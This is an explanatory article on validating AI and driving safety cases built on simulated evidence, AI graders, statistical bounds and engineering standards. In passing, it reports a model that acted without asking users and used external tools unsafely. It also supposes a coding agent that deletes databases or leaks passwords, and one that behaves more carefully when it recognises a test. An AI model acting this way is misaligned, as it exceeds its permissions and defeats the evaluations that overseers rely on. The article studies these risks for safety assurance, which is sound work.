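# Validating safety cases that rely on simulated or AI-generated evidence

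## Safety cases and the evidence they rest on

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades, often because regulators require them. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available.

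Much of the evidence in an AI safety case is indirect because the most important failures are rare, too harmful to cause on purpose, or still in the future. Developers therefore use substitutes such as a simulated road, a replayed conversation, or a second AI model that labels transcripts safe or unsafe. The open problem is how far such results support claims about the real world, which engineers call their validity.

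### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to release a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs commands and calls outside services on a programmer's behalf. The developer claims that the agent will take a severe unauthorised action, such as deleting a production database without permission or sending passwords to an outside server, in fewer than 1 in 100,000 customer sessions. This example is invented, but the behaviour is plausible. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. According to the report, in internal tests the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user and sometimes turned to external tools even where that might be unsafe.

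The developer's statement about 1 in 100,000 sessions is the top-level claim, the conclusion the whole case has to establish. Evidence establishes the facts that support this claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists data, test results, evaluations and simulation results as evidence. Suppose the evidence here is 300,000 simulated sessions in which an AI grader found no severe action.

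An argument step is a rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. For the coding agent, the rule would be that if 300,000 simulated sessions contain no severe action, the rate in real sessions is below 1 in 100,000. The inference is justified only if the simulated sessions resemble real ones, the grader can recognize a severe action, and the agent on sale is the one that was tested. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) calls such additional premises side claims, and each needs its own evidence.

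A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate a claim or a step of the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as customers' logs from an early trial that show two wiped databases in 5,000 sessions. An undermining defeater challenges the evidence. For example, the grader may read the commands that the agent typed but never open the scripts it wrote and ran. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the conclusion, for instance because the simulated sessions lasted ten minutes and customers leave the agent running overnight.

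*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that in Assurance 2.0, a method for building and reviewing safety cases, a claim with an unresolved doubt, or "defeater", counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The developer can refute the defeater, or accept it and change the argument or the system. For the unread scripts, the developer might plant destructive scripts in a few hundred transcripts and check whether the grader flags them. If the grader misses them, the developer must repair it or stop the agent from running its own scripts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that whoever dismisses a defeater should write down why, so that a reviewer can audit the reasoning later.

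### Why direct testing falls short

The obvious way to support a claim about a failure rate is to run the system many times and count. Suppose that each session goes wrong independently with the same unknown probability *p*. The chance that *n* sessions in a row pass without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

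(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A bound of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free sessions, and a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*, so the developer of the coding agent would need about 470,000 sessions in total, with no second failure, to support a bound of 1 in 100,000.

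Systems that meet the claim often fail this test too. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 200,000 sessions, half the rate the claim allows, has only about a 22% chance of completing 300,000 sessions without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be near 1 in 2.8 million.

Showing that catastrophes are rare enough would take an impractical number of clean trials. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one of the first proposals for frontier AI, defines the top-level claim as the probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during a deployment period being below a threshold, for example 0.1%. Spread evenly over 10 million sessions, that threshold is 1 in 10 billion per session, which requires 30 billion clean trials under the 3/*n* rule.

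Reading 300,000 sessions may be a bigger obstacle than running them, since a developer can run many at once. At ten minutes a transcript, reading them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. The sessions also have to be independent and typical of real use, and 300,000 variations on thirty software projects provide much less information than 300,000 independent sessions would. Clymer and colleagues worry in particular about "black swans", inputs rare enough to be missing from the evaluation but common enough to turn up in deployment. The agent also has to stay the same. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, after which the earlier session count no longer strictly applies.

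Other failures would be irresponsible to provoke. Directly testing whether the agent would erase a hospital's patient records would require giving it real records that it could erase. Likewise, a carmaker cannot send real children into the road to test whether its cars will stop.

The calculation also illustrates the difference between failure rate and confidence, which later arguments depend on. The failure rate is a property of the agent, while confidence is the justified degree of belief that a claim about the agent is true. Confidence can differ widely between claims that rest on the same evidence. After 300,000 representative sessions without a failure, a developer has excellent reason to believe that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The same sessions give very little reason to believe that it is below 1 in a million, because an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in a million would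 still get through all 300,000 without a failure 74% of the time.

The 95% in the formula accounts only for bad luck in sampling, so it is not the confidence that a decision-maker should have in the top-level claim. The formula would give the same bound if the simulated sessions were too easy, or if the grader could not recognise a whole class of harmful action. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate even quantitative measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

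### Four kinds of substitute

Developers now have artificial substitutes for four parts of a real trial: the environment in which the system acts, the people who use it, the observer who notices when something goes wrong, and the experts who judge what the results mean.

Developers use a simulator for the environment. In driving and robotics, this has usually been a physics simulator, which computes motion and contact from equations. World models, a newer kind of simulator, are generative models trained on recorded data to predict what happens next in response to an action. The coding agent's environment consists of file systems, command lines and web services, and a language model can simulate these by writing the output that the real tool would have returned. The developer can then give the agent access to a simulated production database and see whether the agent deletes it.

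Developers can simulate users by replaying recorded conversations or by having a language model play the user. In deployment simulation, which uses recordings, a developer takes the opening of a real conversation with an earlier model and has the candidate model write the next response. Recordings preserve what people actually asked for, but they can't show how those people would have reacted to the new agent. A language model playing a programmer can react to the agent throughout a session, but its reactions may not resemble a real programmer's.

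An AI grader, a model that labels another model's behaviour, for example as safe or unsafe, replaces the observer. Reviewing 300,000 transcripts would be impractical without one. In a safety case built on zero failures, the grader's missed failures matter more than its false alarms. A person can check a false alarm and dismiss it, but a missed deletion leaves the count at zero, so the error goes unnoticed.

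The expert is the most recent of the four to have a substitute, in this case an AI model. A developer can ask a model to estimate how much damage an action would have done, or to write part of the safety case. *CoDefeater* (2024) examines using language models to find defeaters, which safety analysts would otherwise do. Clymer and colleagues expect that AI systems and their surroundings may eventually become too complex for people to judge, and that developers will then argue from "deference". In such an argument, AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers assert that the other systems are safe. Developers would need a separate argument that the advisers themselves are trustworthy.

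A single safety case can rely on all four. If the developer uses the same language model to imitate the tools, play the programmer and grade the transcript, one gap in that model's knowledge may undermine all three results. A fault that affects several pieces of evidence in this way is called a shared error, and running more sessions does not remove it.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe this as a change in regulatory philosophy. The regulator set goals instead of prescribing designs, and the operator, who knew the plant best, had to argue that the plant met them. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and its railways after the King's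 Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988. Aviation and defence also adopted safety cases.

The safety case approach has also failed badly. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and Charles Haddon-Cave led the review that followed. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the Nimrod safety case, which the military had outsourced in 2004 and 2005, produced a great deal of paper and missed obvious risks. He called the result "paper safety". Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries have adopted them more because they look sensible than because of conclusive evidence that they work.

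Clymer and colleagues applied safety cases to catastrophic AI risk in March 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) followed in October, citing nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as precedents. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

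### Has the discipline survived the move?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI researchers have adopted little of the safety-case practice established in other industries. All three work at the University of York, a centre of safety-case research. They start from the fact that early papers on frontier AI justify safety cases by their record in those industries. In their view, that record is no reason to use the name "safety case" for work that leaves out the techniques behind it.

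Their main criticism is about timing. In established practice, a safety case develops with the system from the first design decisions until decommissioning, and it rests on a systematic search for hazards. They read the frontier AI literature as mostly defending a finished model at release, on the ground that its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aerospace, where an engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. They also find gaps in the arguments. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack and places evidence directly beneath that claim, with no argument connecting the two.

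This last gap is the serious one for simulated evidence. The doubtful step in the coding agent's case is from 300,000 simulated sessions to real customers, and a case that links the test result directly to the claim omits that step. The omission is easy to correct because it lies in how people write the cases.

The charge about timing is harder to assess. Developers could record what they did in training to make unauthorised actions less likely, and Feakins and colleagues are right that most published sketches include little about this. But the aerospace comparison depends on a kind of design knowledge that AI developers mostly lack. Lee and colleagues observe that nobody builds a large model line by line to a specification of its behaviour, and that developers discover its capabilities after training. No one can at present derive a figure like 1 in 100,000 from a record of careful training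 decisions. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI. A fuller account of development would strengthen the coding agent's case, but the case would still rely mostly on tests, and therefore on the substitutes.

There are signs of progress. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, well before release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists many departures from standard practice in one published case, including unresolved defeaters, but calls the case unusually explicit about its structure. Older industries are also an imperfect standard for comparison. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant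 to protect will ever read one.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing a safety case makes researchers advocates for their own model, at a company that would very likely go ahead even without a good case. He would have companies publish risk reports instead, which collect the strongest evidence on both sides. In response to the objection that a risk report relieves the developer of the burden of proof, he agrees that the burden belongs to the developer but doubts that "the safety case was poorly done" would ever be enough to stop a release. He suggests that developers might still write a safety case, which the risk report would then include and criticise.

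## What it means for a simulation to be valid

A simulated result is useful in a safety case or risk report only if it supports a claim about the real world. Engineers who rely on simulation have separate terms for the checks this requires, and the distinctions matter because a simulator can pass one check and fail another.

### Verification, validation and fidelity

Validation checks that a simulator matches reality well enough for a stated purpose, whereas verification checks that it does what its designers specified. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a framework for judging evidence from test environments, says that how close the match must be also depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Engineers looking for bugs can accept rough physics that would be unacceptable in the evidence for a release.

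Fidelity is how accurately a simulator reproduces selected properties of the real thing, such as the look of wet asphalt or the grip of a tyre. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests, defines it similarly. A simulator can have high fidelity in its images and low fidelity in its braking. Validity depends on both the simulator and the claim, so the same result can be valid for one claim but not for another.

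The validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared simulated results with real ones. It is usually much smaller than the range the simulator can produce. A driving simulator may have a setting for rain, but as Singh and colleagues point out, the setting provides evidence about rainy weather only after a test has measured the relevant responses of the sensors and controls.

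A simulator can look realistic and pass verification without being valid for a particular use. Suppose a driving simulator has photorealistic graphics, and its designers set tyre friction to 0.8, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *μ* is the friction and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h, that is about 12 m. The software computes this correctly, so the simulator passes verification. On a wet road with a friction of 0.4, however, a real car needs about 25 m. If both cars start braking 18 m from a pedestrian, the simulated car stops with almost 6 m to spare, while the real one hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. The simulator is therefore not valid for testing braking on wet roads. It may still be valid for testing whether the cameras detect the pedestrian, but that needs a separate comparison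 with real images.

A crude simulator can be valid for a narrow claim. Suppose a car's sensors detect obstacles at 30 m, and an engineer wants to know whether the car could ever stop in time from 100 km/h on a level road. A model that treats the car as a dot moving along a line is enough. Even if the dot brakes instantly at 1 *g*, about the most that ordinary road tyres can manage, it needs 39 m to stop. Nearly everything the model leaves out, such as reaction time, brake lag and worn tyres, would make the real distance longer. The engineer can therefore trust the model's result that the car cannot stop in time, although the same model would be poor evidence that a car could.

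Suppose that two simulators from different companies both predict a 12 m stop on the wet road, but both companies licensed the same vehicle model. Their agreement is not independent support, because the simulators share any fault in that model. A third simulator with the same model would only make a false result look more secure.

Comparing simulators is still worthwhile, because when two disagree, at least one must be wrong. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of driver-assistance systems in two physics-based simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to see how the choice of simulator affects the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which simulators disagreed about the same system. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted the failures of a lane-keeping system better than either did alone. But it checked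 the predictions against a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle. Because the twin is itself a simulation, the result doesn't show how well the pair would predict failures on a road.

### From simulated sessions to real ones

The coding agent's case depends on the step from 300,000 clean simulated sessions to a failure rate in real ones. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, call this kind of step a substitution. It replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, and a side claim has to justify the equivalence. For simulated evidence, the justification needs five premises:

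1. The grader labelled the simulated outcomes correctly.
2. The test scenarios represent deployment.
3. The simulator responds to the agent's actions as the world would.
4. The agent behaves in the simulator as it would outside.
5. Deployment stays within the validation domain.

Random labelling errors weaken the conclusion proportionally. A grader that misses a random half of severe actions doubles the developer's bound from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, because it would count only half of the failures. Systematic errors, such as never opening the agent's scripts, are worse, because a count of zero puts no limit on the actions that the grader always misses.

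Unrepresentative scenarios can hide a failure rate higher than the developer claims. Suppose the agent is harmless except when it holds the password to a production database, and then it causes severe harm in 1 session out of 500. If it holds the password in 1% of real sessions, the overall failure rate is 1 in 50,000, twice what the developer claims. But if it holds the password in only 0.01% of the simulated sessions, there are 30 such sessions, and the agent has a 94% chance of completing them all without a failure. A developer who knows the real proportions can reweight the results, but 30 sessions without a failure can't bound the failure rate in this group much below 1 in 10.

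Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, base their reliability estimates on an operational profile, a statistical description of how people will use the software. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, distinguish, for cars, between the risk in a single scenario and the average risk that a technology poses to society. A suite of deliberately hard scenarios measures the risk in each scenario, so to calculate the average, the developer also has to know how often each one occurs in real use.

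The simulator's responses matter because they affect what the agent does next. For example, a language model that imitates a command line might report that every command succeeded immediately. On a customer's server, a clean-up command might fail because another program has locked a file, and the agent might retry it with an option that overrides the lock and destroys live data. The simulated sessions would not show this deletion because the command never fails in them. Each wrong response can also lead to more wrong responses, so a long session can drift far from anything that would happen on a real server.

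Even if the simulated tools are perfectly realistic, the agent may act differently in simulation than in deployment. It may recognise the test and take more care than usual. The developer may also have tested it with a shorter time limit, or fewer connected outside services, than customers will use. The 300,000 clean sessions would then show how the agent behaves under conditions in which no customer runs it.

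A deployed agent can operate outside the validation domain even when the simulated scenarios are representative. Suppose 5% of customers leave the agent running overnight, and the developer simulates the same proportion of overnight sessions. If the developer has compared simulated sessions with real ones only up to the first hour, it has no direct evidence that the simulated server is still realistic in the ninth. Customers can also take the agent outside the domain after release, for instance by connecting it to a payroll system that the developer never tried to simulate.

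The conclusion needs all five premises, and strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. For example, a flawless grader is little help if the simulated server never fails. Singh and colleagues turn this into a rule that the weakest necessary part of the evidence limits how strong the claim about deployment can be. This is only an upper limit, because when several premises are doubtful, the conclusion may deserve less confidence than the weakest of them.

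### Open systems and adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers of science have long asked whether anyone can establish such premises. In a 1994 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. By verification they meant proving that the model is true, a far stronger requirement than the engineers' check on the software. In their view, such a proof is possible only in a closed system, such as formal logic, where everything relevant is given. A groundwater model describes an open system. Hydrologists measure the rock at a few boreholes and estimate it everywhere else, and the measurements rest on further assumptions.

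Successful predictions do not prove that a model is correct. Suppose a model predicts that the water table will fall by two metres, and it does. Inferring that the model is correct would affirm the consequent, since a wrong model could have made the same prediction. Two errors may have cancelled out, or several different models may fit the data equally well. A model that matched the past can also fail later because the system has changed. Oreskes and her co-authors concluded that observations can only partly confirm a model, and that they confirm it more strongly when they are numerous and varied.

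A coding agent's environment is open in the same sense. The developer has no complete list of what is on customers' servers, and customers keep changing what is there.

Wendy Parker, a philosopher who has written extensively on climate models, argued in papers published in 2009 and 2020 that we should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends on the question, who uses the model, how they use it and in what circumstances. A model can be false in many respects and still be adequate. For example, a model that represents a car as a dot on a line leaves out almost everything about the car, yet it is adequate for showing that the car cannot stop within 30 m.

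Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that the evidence needed to validate a simulator depends on whether it is used to find failures, compare two versions of a system, give a pass or fail verdict, or estimate operational risk. A simulator that gets many server responses wrong may still uncover real faults in the coding agent, and the developer can confirm each one by hand. Comparing versions requires the simulator to rank them correctly. Singh and colleagues describe a robotics test, SIMPLER, that checks this by running the same control policies on paired real and simulated tasks and comparing the rankings. If a simulator overstates every policy's success rate by 20%, it still ranks them correctly, but the success rates are wrong.

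Parker's approach makes validation possible in principle, though she stresses that it also complicates the work. Testing a simulator's adequacy requires working out what we would observe if it were adequate, which is difficult for rare failures. Suppose the coding agent's simulated and real sessions match in length, in the commands the agent runs and in how often those commands fail. That is good evidence that the simulator can predict ordinary sessions. But the claim about 1 in 100,000 concerns sessions in which something unusual happens, so it needs a further argument that the simulator gets those right too. The objection from 1994 still largely applies here, because observations can only partly confirm the simulator's adequacy for such a claim.

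### Measured gaps in driving tests

In driving research, several teams have run the same tests in a simulator and in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways the results can disagree. A false alarm is a failure that occurs only in the simulator, and it wastes engineers' time. False confidence arises when the simulator does not expose a failure that occurs in reality, which can leave a dangerous fault in a car that has passed its tests.

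Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a full-size car running the open-source driving software Apollo at a site in California. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of the site and simulated 1,294 versions of one situation, in which the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of the simulated cases. This figure does not estimate the danger on real streets, because they chose the ranges of the pedestrian's timings and sampled them evenly.

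The team then tested seven of these cases on the track in 23 runs, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian. The two cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including a collision. The five cases that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, while the simulator had predicted 5.85 m.

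This is a good result for finding faults. The team used the simulator to find cases in which the real car was often unsafe, and the recordings suggested specific causes. The most common was a planner that kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

For a safety claim, the 14 safe runs out of 15 matter more, and they are weak evidence. If the runs are independent, one failure in 15 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of false confidence as high as 28%. To bound that rate at 1 in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 track runs without a failure. Eight people took a full day to set up the equipment and make about 25 runs, so at that pace the testing would take 12,000 days. Directly validating a simulator for a claim about rare failures therefore requires an impractical number of real-world tests, which is the same problem that made the simulator necessary.

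Real runs of the same case also differed. In one case, the closest approach ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs, perhaps partly because staff had to start the dummy by hand. To reduce this source of error, Fremont and colleagues fed the timings recorded in four track runs back into the simulator. The worst mismatch in position or timing along the car's path then averaged 5 to 11 metres or seconds between real and simulated runs, compared with about 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

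In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) made many more runs with a much smaller car. They used three designs of lane-keeping neural network to drive a 1:16 scale car around an 11-metre track and a virtual car around a copy of it. In ordinary driving, the distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the two settings, so comparing only those would have missed a difference in the cars' positions in the lane. The real car took a more jagged path, possibly because of noisier images and delays in its mechanical parts.

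The researchers then disturbed the camera images, either with ordinary corruptions such as blur and fog or with adversarial patterns computed to mislead the networks. Adding up their results for the three designs gives the following numbers of laps without a failure.

| Disturbance to the images | Laps in each setting | Clean laps, simulated | Clean laps, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
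| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 4 | 14 |

Leaving out the adversarial patterns, the cars completed 88 of 285 simulated laps cleanly (31%) and 79 of 285 real ones (28%). These totals make the simulator look more accurate than it was, because its errors partly cancelled, as Oreskes and her co-authors warned they could. The cars did better in simulation than in reality under blur and changes in brightness, and somewhat worse under the rest. The totals also don't show how serious the failures were. The car left the track and could not recover in 191 of the real laps, compared with 152 of the simulated ones. With adversarial patterns, the cars did much worse in simulation than in reality.

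Two features of the experiment make the gap hard to interpret. Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulator and the real car, each on images from its own setting, so part of the difference may come from the networks. They also had no direct measurement of the real car's position on the track, so the "real" results were partly the output of another network that estimated it, which they had trained on simulated images altered to look real. That network's average error was only 2.3 cm on a track 52 cm wide, but they measured that error with the car standing still.

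Both experiments are several years old, and newer simulators may do better. The 2026 survey doesn't show whether they do, because Lambertenghi and colleagues counted and classified studies without pooling the sizes of the gaps. Their counts do show that researchers seldom measure what a safety case needs. Of the 235 studies, 107 reported measures of sensing or perception, only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and three covered sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. Without such measurements it is hard to tell which discrepancies matter. Better images may not change how the car behaves, while a small timing error can reverse a test's pass-or-fail result when the car is braking at its limit.

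Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired simulated and real runs that report false confidence and false alarms separately and keep routine cases apart from borderline ones. Simulation has not yet made road testing unnecessary. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing the real driving needed to validate driver-assistance and automated systems, and found none that could fully replace it.

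## How standards and regulators judge a simulation

Regulators accept simulated evidence even though no simulator is valid for every purpose, so they need a rule for how much validation to demand. Engineers in medicine, spaceflight and road transport have settled on much the same rule. The more a decision depends on a model, and the more harm a wrong decision would do, the stronger the evidence for the model must be. Reviewers use this rule to judge a simulation's credibility, which is the trust it deserves for a stated use.

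### From a question to a standard of evidence

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set out the rule in V&V 40, a 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices. The method works equally well for models of cars.

An engineer starts with the question of interest, which is about the product rather than the model. For example, the question might be whether an automated car travelling at 50 km/h will stop before it reaches a pedestrian who steps onto a wet road 30 m ahead.

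The next step is to define the context of use, which states what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence will be available. Suppose the manufacturer simulates thousands of these encounters with different tyres, surfaces and depths of water. If the car stops every time, the manufacturer will approve it for wet city streets without testing it on a wet track.

The engineer then grades model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight given to the model relative to other evidence, and here it is high because there is no other evidence. Decision consequence is the harm a wrong decision could cause, which is also high because a pedestrian could die. V&V 40 combines the two into "model risk", which isn't a probability despite its name. A team might grade influence and consequence as low, medium or high and read the model risk off a grid.

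The model risk determines the credibility goals, which specify how rigorous each part of the evidence must be. V&V 40 lists thirteen factors, which cover the software, the numerical solution, the model's form and inputs, the physical tests used for comparison, the agreement between simulated and physical results, and the relevance of those tests to the context of use. For each factor, the team lists possible activities from least to most rigorous and chooses one that suits the model risk.

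Suppose the simulator in this example assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes take full effect and a tyre friction coefficient of 0.4. The simulated car travels 4.2 m during the delay and 24.6 m while braking, so it stops about 1.3 m short of the pedestrian. If the real stopping distance is more than about 4% longer than the simulated one, the car hits the pedestrian. A simulator that is accurate to within 10% might be good enough for many design decisions, but it can't show whether this car would stop in time.

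The goals change if the manufacturer uses the same simulator differently. Suppose it uses simulation only to find the fifty most dangerous encounters, and then runs all fifty on a wet track before deciding. The consequence of a wrong decision is as serious as before, but the model's influence is lower because the track tests now carry much of the weight. The manufacturer might set goals like these:

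| Factor | Simulation alone decides | Simulation selects cases for the track |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and tyres in the physical tests | Several cars, with tyres from new to nearly worn out | One car with two sets of tyres |
| Road conditions in the physical tests | Every type of surface and depth of water in the approved range | One wet surface |
| Inputs to the simulator | Friction measured on the track on the day of each test | Published friction values |
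| Agreement of results | Stopping distances within 4%, after allowing for measurement error | Dangerous cases ranked above easy ones |

The less demanding goals still matter, because a simulator that ranks the cases badly can leave the most dangerous one off the track.

Finally, the team checks whether the evidence meets the goals. If it doesn't, the team can collect more evidence, improve the model, or change the context of use. For instance, the manufacturer could limit the car to 40 km/h in the wet. The predicted stopping distance would then be 19 m, and the real distance could be 50% longer without changing the answer.

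V&V 40 contains no formula for converting model risk into an amount of evidence, so the team and its reviewers have to agree on the amount. The method is also hard to apply to rare, severe failures. The coding agent's model risk is high because its safety case rests almost entirely on simulation and an error could destroy a customer's data. High model risk calls for rigorous validation, but there are too few real examples of severe actions to do it. The developer can partly solve this by reducing the model's influence. If the agent has to ask a person before deleting anything, and the developer tests that safeguard separately, the case no longer depends on the simulation alone.

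### What NASA added

NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers used a model called Crater to estimate the damage to the shuttle's protective tiles. Crater's calibration tests had used projectiles hundreds of times smaller than the foam. The model predicted that the foam could penetrate the full thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted this prediction, partly because Crater had overestimated damage from small projectiles.

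The engineers were using Crater far outside its validation domain, where they had little basis to trust or correct its output. NASA's standard therefore requires analysts to give the decision-maker the result, its uncertainty and an assessment of the model's credibility, and to warn them of any violated assumptions or exceeded limits. In V&V 40's terms, they learn which credibility goals the team missed.

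The standard also covers the model's whole life. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 revision's requirements as traceable data, verification, validation, technical review and management of the product and process. Engineers must revisit these requirements whenever they modify the model, a process that Barbedienne and colleagues consider suitable mainly for models used in highly critical decisions.

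### The 2026 rules for automated cars

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while active. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle design before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries without type approval. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, voted for it and three abstained, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

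The global regulation takes effect only when countries write it into national law. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explained in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country is expected to begin incorporating some or all of it, and that a country that finds it cannot do so notifies the UN. Sources differ on when the rules start to apply. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported entry into force about a month after adoption, while *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that sells validation software, gives January 2027 for Regulation No. 185.

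Both sets of rules require a safety case, which the manufacturer supports with simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese delegate who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The type-approval authority reviews the case under the UN regulation, and a designated assessor reviews it under the global one, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

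The rules treat simulation as a toolchain, a set of connected programs that might include models of the road, the weather, the sensors, the vehicle and other traffic. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by Elliot London of the driving simulator company rFpro, describes the draft requirements. Manufacturers have to document the toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, and estimate its numerical errors. They also have to review the validation tests and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. The draft required the quality of the simulation to be proportionate to the risk, the same principle as in V&V 40, and set no fixed level of fidelity.

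A late amendment added a requirement that manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on confirmatory testing, which an assessor uses to check the manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the proposal as allowing virtual tests that stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. For example, an assessor could not use a toolchain whose scope is limited to dry roads to test how a car responds when snow begins to fall. The tests may cover conditions inside, at the edge of, or outside the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system.

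The draft guidance is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations, and negotiators have struggled with parts of it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the sub-group on testing considered several ways to analyse criticality, agreed on none, and proposed deleting the passage. Manufacturers would have to use UN guidelines from 2024 instead. In credibility assessment, criticality usually means how much harm an error in a tool could do. If it means that here, manufacturers and authorities in different countries may demand quite different amounts of evidence for the same simulator.

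A credible simulator also supplies only some of the numbers in a safety case. Op den Camp and de Gelder, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, describe how to estimate the risk from an automated car in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025):

risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

Exposure, how often the car meets a scenario, is estimated from recorded traffic. Simulation provides the probability and severity of a crash. If wet-road encounters with pedestrians are three times as common in the city where the car drives as in the traffic database, the estimated risk from them is a third of the true risk, even with a perfect simulator. Op den Camp and de Gelder therefore want manufacturers to document the validation of the simulator, the scenario database, the software that generates test scenarios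 and the test-track equipment. They leave open how to carry out that validation. They also criticise the UN's assessment method, which was still in development when they wrote, for lacking tools to apply it.

### The European rules

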